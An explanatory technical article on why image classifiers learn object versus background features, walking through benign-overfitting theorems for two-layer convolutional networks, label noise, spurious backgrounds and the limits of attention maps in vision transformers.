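# How image classifiers learn to respond to object patches rather than background patches

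## Image patches, features and the two kinds of background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "shopping cart". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network gives the right labels to a large collection of labelled pictures. The usual collection is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

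The two dominant designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers, both process a picture as a set of patches, small regions a few pixels or a few dozen pixels across. In a photograph labelled "cow", the patches that show part of the cow are object patches, and the rest, which show grass, sky or fence, are background patches. A network can often get the label right from either kind. Which kind it learns to respond to depends on how training updates its weights and on the pictures.

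### One filter, every patch

A convolutional filter is a list of weights $w$ with one entry for each number in a patch. A 3×3-pixel colour patch holds 27 numbers, so its filter has 27 weights. The network multiplies the filter and patch entry by entry and adds the products. This sum, the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$, is large when the patch points in the same direction as the filter. An activation function $\sigma$ then replaces negative sums with zero, and some versions also raise the positive ones to a power. The network repeats this with the same weights at every patch of the picture.

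The network then pools each filter's responses by adding or averaging them over all positions. This leaves one number per filter, which measures how strongly its pattern occurred across the whole image. Responses to the fence and the cow are weighted equally. Practical networks stack dozens of convolutional layers before pooling. Filters in the later layers take patches of earlier responses as input, so each covers a wide region of the original image.

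Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, use about the smallest network that still has this structure. It has two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, with $m$ filters for each, and it computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p}\sigma(\langle w_{+1,r}, x_p\rangle) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p}\sigma(\langle w_{-1,r}, x_p\rangle),$$

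where $p$ runs over the patches. A positive $f$ means class $+1$.

### Tokens and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ non-overlapping patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A trainable matrix turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned position vector that encodes the patch's location. The network also puts a CLS (for "class") token, which corresponds to no patch, in front of the patch tokens. After the last layer, a classification head reads only the CLS token and computes one score, called a logit, for each class.

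In between, tokens exchange content through attention. Each token yields three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplication with trained matrices. To update token $i$, the layer takes the inner product of its query with the key of every token $j$, divides by the square root of the vectors' length $D_h$, and applies the softmax, which exponentiates the results and divides them by their sum:

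$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\langle q_i, k_j\rangle/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_{l}\exp(\langle q_i, k_l\rangle/\sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each $i$. With three tokens and scaled inner products of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so a modest lead in score gives a token most of the weight. Each layer runs several such heads in parallel, and the standard "Base" model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The layer adds the heads' combined output to the old token, and a small network then processes each token separately.

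A convolutional layer draws only on neighbouring positions. An attention layer can draw on the whole picture, even in the first layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers do. A few layers later, a token that began as a patch of grass may therefore hold information about a cow elsewhere in the picture. This flexibility means that transformers need more training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformers fell behind comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but overtook them when trained on far larger datasets.

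### What a training step does to a filter

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For two classes, the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ with $z = y \cdot f(x)$, where $y$ is the true label, $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is small when $f(x)$ has the same sign as $y$ and a large magnitude. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of pictures. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives this version as the standard rule.

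For the two-class network above, one step changes a filter of class $j$ as follows, with $\eta$ the step size and $n$ the number of pictures:

$$w_{j,r} \;\leftarrow\; w_{j,r} + \frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p} |\ell'_i|\;\sigma'(\langle w_{j,r}, x_{i,p}\rangle)\; j\, y_i\; x_{i,p}.$$

Each step adds scaled copies of the training patches to the filter, with a plus sign for patches from pictures of the filter's own class and a minus sign for patches from the other class. The factor $|\ell'_i|$ is near 1 for a picture that the network gets badly wrong and near 0 for one it already classifies with confidence, so pictures contribute less as the network fits them. The factor $\sigma'$ is zero unless the filter already responds to the patch. If $\sigma$ involves a power above 1, $\sigma'$ also grows with the response, which amplifies small early preferences.

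The label $y_i$ belongs to the whole picture, so no term in the formula marks one patch as cow and another as grass. Repetition across pictures can still separate them. In the data of Cao and colleagues, every picture has one object patch, equal to $y\mu$ for a fixed vector $\mu$, and one patch of random noise. Multiplying $y_i$ by $y_i\mu$ always gives $\mu$, so all the pictures push the filter along the same line, while each picture's noise patch pushes it in a different, unrelated direction. Growth of the weights along $\mu$ is called signal learning, and growth along the noise of individual training pictures is called noise memorization. The proofs of Cao and colleagues split every filter into these parts. With few pictures, or a faint object beside a strong background, noise memorization can outpace signal learning.

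Vision transformers face the same shortage of guidance, and the loss reaches their patch tokens only indirectly. It is applied only to the final CLS token (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*), so training changes the patch tokens only through their effect on what the CLS token collects.

### Feature learning and the kernel regime

A feature is a direction in patch space, or more loosely a visual pattern, to which a filter, neuron or attention head responds. A feature need not belong to an object. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) shows a gravel feature in the fifth layer of a transformer. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, this feature is active on the road but not on the lizard.

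Gradient descent can fit a training set without producing new features. Under some combinations of network width, learning rate and initial weight size, each weight barely changes, but the many tiny changes together are enough to lower the loss. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point, which is a weighted sum of fixed features determined by the random initial weights. This is the kernel regime, also known as lazy training. In the feature-learning regime, the filters themselves change direction, so an account of how they turn toward objects has to concern this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, pushed wide convolutional networks into the kernel regime by multiplying their output by ten million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test accuracy was 61.7% against 89.7% with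 ordinary training for one architecture, and 56.7% against 91.0% for another. Part of that gap comes from difficulty of optimisation, since the linearised networks were hardly more accurate on their training images than on the test images.

### Clutter and pasture

Background comes in two kinds, and they do different damage.

In a set of coffee mug photographs, one mug stands beside a green stapler, another on a newspaper, and a third in front of a window. These are examples of noise background, which varies from picture to picture and carries no information about the label. A network can still use it to fit the training data. If the stapler appears in only one training picture, a filter that matches it lets the network classify that picture correctly but is useless for any other mug. Cao and colleagues point out that when patches have more dimensions than there are training pictures, a classifier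 that depends on the noise alone can fit every training picture and still guess at random on new ones.

The other kind is predictive background, which is correlated with the label in the training pictures but isn't part of the object. The standard example is grass in pictures of cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition system a picture of a cow on an Alpine pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach", but nothing closer to "cow" than "mammal".

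Beery and colleagues then measured the effect of place on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, each fixed at one spot. A classifier got 19.06% of pictures wrong at locations it had seen in training and 41.04% wrong at new ones. The species mix differed from camera to camera, so the view was a clue to the animal. Background is probably not the whole explanation. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change with location.

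The training step above explains why the two kinds of background have different effects. Clutter pushes a filter in scattered directions, so its influence tends to fade as more pictures are added, and a classifier that has memorised clutter makes errors on fresh test pictures. Grass recurs with the label "cow", so its pushes add up just as the cow's do. More photographs from the same source don't fix this, and a test set from that source won't reveal it, because the cows there also stand on grass. The error appears only when the classifier is shown cows against a different background.

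### What "using the object" can mean

The claim that a network uses the object rather than the background can answer three separate questions, and the answers need not agree.

The most direct way to find which input patches change the prediction is to remove or replace patches and run the network again. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) removes one token at a time and reports ImageNet classes in which predictions for many images depend heavily on things like watermarks or background artifacts. If two patches carry the same clue, however, removing only one of them changes the prediction little, so this test can miss both.

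A map of the CLS token's attention weights may not show what the decision rests on, though people often read it that way. An attention weight is only a token's share in a mix, and by the late layers the token may hold content from anywhere in the picture. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this reading on DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. The versions they studied include registers, extra blank tokens in which a network can keep information about the whole picture. They rebuilt the output of the last attention layer from the patch tokens alone. In the two smaller models, the result matched the full output almost perfectly. In the two larger ones it did not, and in one example from the largest model the two outputs were essentially unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092, even though the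 attention map was clean and easy to interpret.

Information about an object often sits in the network at positions other than the object's own. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) introduced registers because certain outlier patch tokens had been collecting information about the whole picture. These outliers have unusually long vectors, but they are not simply the tokens with the most attention. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues found a DINOv2 model in which a token that dominated the attention map had a vector of ordinary length. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classification head that normally reads the CLS token and applied it, unchanged, to single patch tokens after the last layer. It was still right on 75.75% of ImageNet test pictures on average, against 84.20% in normal use, so even a token from a corner of the sky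 evidently holds the label by then.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, give the strongest reason to distinguish where a network stores class information from what its prediction uses. They scored every patch token for the correct class and counted the pictures in which object tokens outscored background tokens on average. This held for 98.4% of pictures in a standard transformer, but for 6.4% in one of the same size trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The second model also classified accurately. They also proved that, in a toy transformer with a single attention block, one setting of the weights gives object tokens the higher average score and another gives them the lower, while the predictions are identical in every picture. The loss is therefore identical too, so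 it does not distinguish the two arrangements. The toy model does not predict which arrangement a real network will reach, but it shows that a map of token scores cannot be read as a map of what the prediction depends on.

A full-size network can classify images accurately without the patches whose final tokens are most similar to the CLS token. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) masked these patches, which made up more than half of the picture, and accuracy did not fall. Masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply.

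### What each kind of evidence can reach

Proofs can establish causes because they follow every weight throughout training, but they cover only networks of one or two layers and patches drawn from a formula. Comparisons of training procedures use real photographs, but they mostly measure accuracy, which many things besides the choice of patch can affect. Planting the backgrounds lets an experimenter control exactly how well those backgrounds predict the label, although the resulting pictures are artificial. Measurements of trained filters show which patterns the weights amplify, but not whether the final prediction depends on them. Swapping the background behind an object tests that dependence directly, though only in the finished network, so it does not show how training produced the dependence. Tracking patch responses during full-size training shows when those responses change. However,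 the tracked quantities, such as the patch score (the similarity between a patch's final representation and that of the whole picture), measure where information is located, so a removal test is needed to determine whether the prediction depends on the same patches.

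## Proofs for convolutional filters on object and noise patches

Nobody can write down an exact probability distribution for photographs, so proofs about object and background patches have to use artificial pictures. Cao and colleagues use pictures with two patches, one for the object and one for the background. They proved that a small convolutional network trained on these pictures either learns the object or memorizes the backgrounds, depending on the number of training pictures and how faint the object is. Later proofs mostly keep the same pictures and change one assumption at a time, which helps show which assumptions matter.

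### The two-patch model

Each picture consists of the object patch $y\mu$ and a noise patch $\xi$, in random order. The fixed vector $\mu$ has $d$ entries, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Cao and colleagues fill $\xi$ with Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers of standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and subtract any component along $\mu$. When $d$ is large, random vectors of this kind all have nearly the same length, $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

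$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}} .$$

The network is the two-class one given earlier, with $m$ filters per class and activation $\sigma(z) = \max(0,z)^q$, where $q$ is above 2. With $q=3$, a response of 0.1 becomes 0.001 and a response of 2 becomes 8. The output weights are fixed at $+1/m$ and $-1/m$, so gradient descent changes only the filters, which start as small random vectors with entries of typical size $\sigma_0$.

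Two of these choices make the object easier to find than it is in a photograph. One is that the object patch is identical in every picture of a class, whereas patches showing real cows vary. A varying object patch can be split into a part that recurs and a remainder that differs from picture to picture. Only the recurring part adds up over the training set, so its length should be the signal strength in the SNR, and the remainder behaves roughly like extra noise.

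The other assumption is that the noise is exactly orthogonal to $\mu$, so noise patches have no overlap with the object. This is mostly a convenience, and *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops it. The inner product with $\mu$ is about $\sigma_p\|\mu\|$ in magnitude for an ordinary Gaussian patch and $\|\mu\|^2$ for the object patch, so the overlap hardly matters as long as $\|\mu\|$ is several times larger than $\sigma_p$.

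### Splitting a filter into an object part and noise parts

Since each step of gradient descent adds scaled copies of the training patches to a filter, everything that training adds on these pictures is a multiple of $\mu$ or of one of the $n$ noise patches. At any moment the filter therefore equals its random starting value plus a sum of those vectors:

$$w_{j,r} = w_{j,r}^{(0)} + j\,\gamma_{j,r}\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^n \rho_{j,r,i}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2} .$$

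Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to read. The number $\gamma_{j,r}$ is the change in the filter's response to its own class's object since the start of training, and $\rho_{j,r,i}$ is approximately the change in its response to the background of picture $i$. Signal learning means growth of $\gamma$, and noise memorization means growth of the $\rho$'s. Training a network with millions of possible weight settings now comes down to following a list of numbers, each with its own update rule:

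$$\gamma_{j,r} \leftarrow \gamma_{j,r} + \frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^n |\ell_i'|\,\sigma'(\langle w_{j,r},y_i\mu\rangle)\,\|\mu\|^2,$$

$$\rho_{j,r,i} \leftarrow \rho_{j,r,i} + \frac{\eta}{nm}\,|\ell_i'|\,\sigma'(\langle w_{j,r},\xi_i\rangle)\,\|\xi_i\|^2\; j y_i .$$

The rule for $\gamma$ sums over the whole training set, while the rule for $\rho_i$ has a single term, from image $i$. The terms in the rule for $\gamma$ are never negative, so $\gamma$ never decreases. The noise coefficient $\rho_i$ increases if image $i$ belongs to the filter's class and decreases otherwise. The decrease soon stops because $\sigma'$ is zero once the filter's response to $\xi_i$ is negative.

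### The race

Early in training, every output of the network is close to zero, so $|\ell_i'|$ is close to $1/2$ for every picture. The object and the clutter then differ only in the length of their vectors and in the number of pictures pushing. Among the filters of class $+1$, take the one that happens to start with the largest response $a$ to $\mu$. About half the training set pushes it in the same direction, which cancels the $1/n$ in front of the sum, and each step gives roughly

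$$a \leftarrow a + c\,\frac{\eta}{m}\,\|\mu\|^2\, a^{q-1},$$

where $c$ collects constants. For the response $b$ to the noise patch of one particular picture, the $1/n$ stays:

$$b \leftarrow b + c\,\frac{\eta}{nm}\,\|\xi\|^2\, b^{q-1}.$$

(The two constants differ a little, which doesn't affect the scaling.) Since $q-1$ is larger than 1, growth compounds: the larger the response, the faster it rises. A quantity that follows $da/dt = k\,a^{q-1}$ from a small start $a_0$ creeps along for a while and then shoots up at about time $1/\big((q-2)\,k\,a_0^{\,q-2}\big)$. The random starting weights give $a_0 \approx \sigma_0\|\mu\|$ and $b_0 \approx \sigma_0\|\xi\|$. Substituting these gives the time to learn the object and the time to memorize a noise patch:

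$$T_{\text{signal}} \propto \frac{m}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\|\mu\|^q}, \qquad T_{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{n\,m}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\|\xi\|^q}, \qquad \frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}} \approx n\cdot\text{SNR}^q .$$

Two of the $q$ factors of length come from the update, because adding a multiple of $\mu$ to a filter changes its response to $\mu$ by that multiple times $\|\mu\|^2$. The other $q-2$ come from the random starting weights, which give a longer vector a larger initial response.

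If $q=3$ and the background patch has four times the norm of the object patch, then SNR is $1/4$ and $\text{SNR}^3$ is $1/64$. The noise response starts out four times larger than the object response, and each picture pushes it 16 times harder. Whether the object response can catch up depends on the number of pictures.

| | $n = 640$ | $n = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting growth rate, object response | 1 | 1 |
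| Starting growth rate, response to one noise patch | $16 \times 4 / 640 = 0.1$ | $16 \times 4 / 16 = 4$ |
| $T_{\text{noise}}/T_{\text{signal}} = n\cdot\text{SNR}^3$ | 10 | 0.25 |
| Growth of the slower response by the time the faster one takes off | about 11% | about 33% |

With 640 images, the filter learns the object while its responses to individual backgrounds have barely changed. With 16, it memorizes the backgrounds before its response to the object has grown by more than a third. Because this growth compounds, a network with these activations ends up learning mainly one or the other.

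The table shows the mechanism, but the theorem wouldn't cover either column. For $q=3$, Cao and colleagues require $d$ to be at least of order $m^4n^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 640 images and ten filters per class, that is about $1.7\times10^{15}$, whereas a 16×16 colour patch has 768 values. The ratio of 10 is also too small for the sufficient condition in their proof, which multiplies an unspecified constant by 4,096 and by logarithms.

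The very large dimension keeps the noise patches nearly orthogonal to each other. Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a filter that has memorized $n$ backgrounds can have a response of up to about $n/\sqrt{d}$ to a different background. The proof requires this response to stay below the filter's starting response, which for $q=3$ must itself be below roughly $1/(m^2n)$. Both conditions can hold only if $n/\sqrt{d}$ is below $1/(m^2n)$, which gives $d$ above $m^4n^4$.

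Benign overfitting (fitting the training set almost perfectly with a low test error) doesn't always need high-dimensional inputs. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove it for inputs of fixed dimension. Some neurons in their network start out responding only to tiny regions of the input space, and the trained network fits the random errors in the training data with narrow spikes. However, their inputs are points spread evenly over a sphere, with no object patches, and their starting weights are very different from those normally used.

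### Why an early lead lasts

The comparison of growth rates applies only to the beginning of training. Once some coefficient reaches a size of order 1, the network starts to classify images correctly, the factors $|\ell_i'|$ shrink at different rates, and the simple growth rules no longer hold. A coefficient that grew more slowly at first could in principle catch up during the long period that follows, so Cao and colleagues split the proof into two stages to rule this out.

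If the filters learn the object faster than the noise, then at the end of the early stage the best filter of each class has an object coefficient of at least 2, and every noise coefficient is at most half of $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, the size of a typical random response at the start. For the later stage, the proof compares the network with a reference set of filters that contains the starting weights plus a large multiple of $\mu$ and no memorized noise. Each step reduces the squared distance to this reference by an amount proportional to the current training loss, apart from a small allowance. Because the initial distance is finite, the training loss summed over all the remaining steps is finite too.

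This limits memorization. Each noise coefficient grows in proportion to the loss on its picture times the $(q-1)$th power of a response that is still tiny. Over all the remaining steps, this growth at most doubles the bound on the noise coefficients. The object coefficients can't fall, so the gap between the two remains until the training loss is as small as desired. When noise is ahead, the argument is the same, except that the reference is built from the noise patches.

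The two theorems hold with probability at least $1-1/d$ over the random pictures and starting weights. If $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ exceeds a logarithmic factor, then at some step the training loss is below any chosen $\epsilon$ and the test loss is at most $6\epsilon + \exp(-n^2)$. On a new picture, the filters' responses to the unfamiliar background stay below $1/2$. The output therefore differs by at most 1 from the output on a well-fitted training picture, so the loss is less than 6 times as large. The term $\exp(-n^2)$ accounts for the rare background that produces a large response.

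If instead $1/(n\cdot\text{SNR}^q)$ exceeds a logarithmic factor, the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, but the object coefficients stay near their starting scale and the test loss remains above a constant. This is harmful overfitting, and the training loss alone does not distinguish it from the other case. The outcome in a narrow band between the two cases remains unsettled.

In both theorems, the total movement of the filters can grow with the width of the network, so neither is in the kernel regime, where weights barely move.

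### Plain ReLU: memorizing the noise and still getting it right

Most practical networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, without a power. Its slope is 1 whenever a filter responds, so a strong response grows no faster than a weak one. In *Initialization Matters*, Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024) describe the coefficients as growing linearly with ReLU, exponentially with a squared activation, and faster than exponentially with higher powers. Cao and colleagues could analyze only the leading filter because its growth compounded and left the others behind. This doesn't happen with ReLU, so the race argument fails.

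Kou and colleagues found something else to hold on to. They show that once a filter responds to the background of a picture from its own class, it goes on responding to it for the rest of training. Each filter therefore receives pushes from a steady share of the backgrounds, and its object coefficient and its summed noise coefficients grow in a fixed proportion:

$$\frac{\gamma_{j,r}}{\sum_i \rho_{j,r,i}} \;\approx\; \text{SNR}^2 \quad\text{(up to constants, counting only the positive } \rho\text{'s)}.$$

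Both grow throughout, and neither shuts the other out. Kou and colleagues also show that the noise coefficients all reach order 1, so their sum is of order $n$ and the object coefficient is of order $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. A new picture then sets two responses against each other. Its object patch produces a response of about $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. Its background is nearly orthogonal to each of the $n$ memorized ones, and the leftover overlaps add up at random to about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The object prevails when

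$$n\cdot\text{SNR}^2 \gg \sqrt{n/d}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad n\|\mu\|^4 \gg \sigma_p^4\, d .$$

This is the threshold in their theorem. They also let the labels be wrong with a small probability $p$ in both the training and test pictures, so no classifier can have a test error below $p$. When $n\|\mu\|^4$ is larger than a constant times $\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at most $p + \exp(-n\|\mu\|^4/(C\sigma_p^4 d))$ for some constant $C$. When $n\|\mu\|^4$ is smaller than another constant times $\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at least $p+0.1$. The dimension $d$ has to exceed roughly $n^2$ and $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$, but it does not have to grow polynomially with the number of filters. This is a much weaker condition than $m^4n^4$, though 640 pictures would still require patches of more than 400,000 numbers.

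The condition on $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$ means that $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is small, so the object coefficient ends up smaller than the coefficient on a typical training picture's own background. Oddly, the theorem shows that these networks can still classify new pictures about as well as possible, even though they have thoroughly memorized the backgrounds of their training pictures.

For example, suppose there are 100 pictures, the patch dimension is one million and the SNR is 0.02. With ReLU, the response to a new picture's object is about 0.04 and the stray response to its background is about 0.01, so the network usually gets the sign right. By contrast, in the race with $q=3$, $n\cdot\text{SNR}^3$ is 0.0008, and the network would memorize the noise more than a thousand times sooner than it would learn the object.

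Some of this disagreement arises because Cao and colleagues bound the test loss, while Kou and colleagues bound the share of pictures the network misclassifies. An output of 0.04 gives the right label, but its loss is about 0.67, barely below the 0.69 for an output of zero. Judged by test loss, the ReLU network in this example also overfits harmfully.

### Wrong labels in the training data

In the two-patch model, a wrongly labelled picture, such as a cow labelled "sheep", pushes the filters along $\mu$ in the wrong direction because its object patch is evidence against its label. The network can fit such a picture only by using its background patch. The wrong labels here are fixed in the dataset, unlike the label noise that some training procedures add anew at every step.

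The rule for the object coefficient now has terms of both signs. With $S_+$ for the correctly labelled pictures and $S_-$ for the others, it reads

$$\gamma_{j,r} \leftarrow \gamma_{j,r} + \frac{\eta}{nm}\Big[\sum_{i\in S_+}|\ell'_i|\,\sigma'(\cdot) - \sum_{i\in S_-}|\ell'_i|\,\sigma'(\cdot)\Big]\|\mu\|^2 .$$

Even a small minority of wrongly labeled pictures could decrease $\gamma$ if their factors $|\ell_i'|$ were much larger than the rest. Kou and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the factors stay within a constant multiple of one another. When the network fits one picture much better than another, the first picture's factor shrinks, so it contributes less to the updates and the network's fit on the second catches up. Since most pictures are correctly labeled and each contributes about as much as a wrongly labeled one, $\gamma$ keeps rising.

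Kou and colleagues tested the theory on 20 synthetic images with 10% of labels flipped and ten filters per class, varying $d$ from 100 to 1,100 and $\|\mu\|$ from 1 to 11. With $\|\mu\|=5$ and $d=100$, the training loss went to zero and the test error settled at 0.1, the lowest value possible. Here $d$ is below $n^2 = 400$, so the result holds somewhat outside the conditions of the proof. However, the "balance" between images is loose. The gap between the best-fitted and worst-fitted image stayed under 6, which still allows one image's factor to be about 400 times another's.

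The balance depends on the object being faint. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses ReLU networks on nearly the same data, but with $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ of order 1 and a constant fraction of labels flipped. The object coefficient $\gamma$ is then as large as the noise coefficients $\rho$, and the network's score for the given label separates correctly labelled pictures from wrongly labelled ones. The score is roughly $\gamma + \rho$ when the label is correct, because the object and the memorized background both support it, and roughly $\rho - \gamma$ when the label is wrong, because they oppose each other.

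Training therefore has two phases. In the first, $\gamma$ is larger than every $\rho$, and the network assigns every picture to its true class, which counts as a training error for the mislabelled ones. In the second, most of the remaining loss comes from the mislabelled pictures, which push $\gamma$ down. With one label in ten flipped, $\gamma$ starts to fall once the average $|\ell_i'|$ among the mislabelled pictures is about nine times that among the others. It never falls to zero, because a lower $\gamma$ narrows the gap in average $|\ell_i'|$ until the correctly labelled majority outweighs the mislabelled pictures again. Meanwhile, the network memorizes the backgrounds of the mislabelled pictures. By the time the training loss is near zero, $\rho$ exceeds $\gamma$ for a constant fraction of them, and the network predicts their wrong labels.

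This supports two existing practices, early stopping and using the loss to separate the two groups. Stopping at the end of the early phase gives a test error of at most $\exp(-d/(C'n))$, for a constant $C'$. At that moment, a loss threshold of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ also separates the groups exactly, since a picture's loss is above $\log 2$ precisely when the network disagrees with its label. One can't compute the right moment in practice, so Han and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy on held-out pictures peaks.

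The weak point in their proof that continued training does harm is its test set. Each test picture has the background of a randomly chosen training picture, with fresh noise added. Backgrounds that the network memorized from mislabelled pictures therefore reappear in testing, and the theorem gives a test error of at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. A fixed wildlife camera that films the same clearing for training and testing might produce such pictures. With entirely fresh backgrounds, however, the quantity in Kou and colleagues' threshold is of order $d/n$, which is large. Their formula therefore suggests benign overfitting, although their conditions do not quite cover an object this strong.

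The experiments show the two phases. On 100 artificial pictures with 10% of labels flipped, accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell to zero and then climbed, and the noise coefficients of those pictures overtook the object coefficient. Without flipped labels, the object coefficient stayed ahead throughout. Han and colleagues also trained VGG, a deep convolutional network, on the aeroplane and automobile pictures of CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled pictures again dipped and then rose to 100%. Test accuracy, here measured on ordinary photographs, stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels.

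They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, on some of the mislabelled pictures. At epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the maps highlighted wings and car outlines. At epochs 81 and 121, the highlighted pixels were scattered over the background. This matches what the theory predicts for these pictures, though the maps were only judged by eye.

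### Noise that isn't the same for every class

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that large networks rarely show the harmful overfitting that these theorems predict. They also cite experiments in which memorizing unusual training examples improves accuracy on new examples. The rarity of harmful overfitting is a weak objection, because the theorems also predict benign overfitting under some conditions, and practical datasets may meet them. The benefit of memorizing is harder to reconcile with the two-patch model, where a memorized background never helps classify another image.

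Xu and Chen attribute the problem to the assumption that the noise distribution does not depend on the label. Their model has $K$ classes, each with its own object vector $u_k$. The noise patch of a class-$k$ image is $A_k\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is random and the matrix $A_k$ gives the noise a shape typical of that class. Unusual ways of writing the digit 7 might be an example, since they differ from one another but resemble each other more than they resemble an unusual 4. A filter that memorizes one unusual 7 then responds slightly to another.

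Their theorem keeps the old threshold and adds another route to low error. When the object is strong enough, the test error is small for all pictures, and for noise of the same shape in every class the condition matches that of Kou and colleagues. When it isn't, a network can still do well on what Xu and Chen call long-tailed pictures, provided that the ratio

$$\Gamma_{k,j} = \frac{|S_k|\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{|S_j|\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2}$$

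is large for every other class $j$. Here $|S_k|$ is the number of training pictures in class $k$, and the squared norms measure how strongly the noise of two classes overlaps. If all classes have equal size and the same noise, the ratio is 1 and memorization brings nothing. Overfitting is harmful only when both the object and this ratio are weak. The formula also implies that adding pictures to class $j$ can worsen the error bound for unusual pictures of class $k$, because the memorized noise of the larger class drowns out that of the smaller.

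Xu and Chen define "long-tailed" pictures as those whose noise patch already draws a strong response from the trained network's filters for the correct class, so the finding that memorization helps on them is a little less striking than it sounds. The noise in this model also carries information about the label, so it isn't clutter in the original sense. It could stand for the variable part of the object or for a setting that goes with the class, like grass behind cows, and the model represents both in the same way. A network that relies on the grass could therefore still have a low test error in this model.

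### Training the output layer, and adding depth

All these proofs fix the output weights at their initial values of $\pm1/m$, whereas real training updates every layer. Shang and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network on the two-patch data by gradient descent, starting every output weight at the same value $v_0$. They found that if $v_0$ is above a certain threshold, the filters grow quickly while the output weights change little relative to their initial size. The condition for benign overfitting is then that $\|\mu\|^4/\sigma_p^4$ is above about $d/n$, which matches the condition of Kou and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

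Below the threshold, the filters first grow until they reach a particular ratio to the output weights, and from then on the two layers grow together. Benign overfitting now requires

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_p} \gtrsim \frac{1}{m\,v_0^2},$$

so halving $v_0$ means that the object vector has to be twice as long. At the threshold value of $v_0$ the two conditions agree. The fixed output layer is therefore a fair simplification for networks that start with large output weights, and too optimistic for the rest. In neither case can one read off from the pictures alone whether the network will learn the object, since the starting weights have a say too.

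The hardest assumption for theorists to remove has been that the network is shallow. In a two-layer network, each patch pushes a filter by a scaled copy of that patch, and the label directly sets the sign. In a deeper network, the sign and size of the push on an early filter also depend on all the later filters, which are changing at the same time. Later filters also take in responses from a wide region that may contain both object and background, so they can't be split cleanly into object vectors and noise vectors. Theorists have extended the two-patch approach to vision transformers, which have their own thresholds, but in similarly shallow models.

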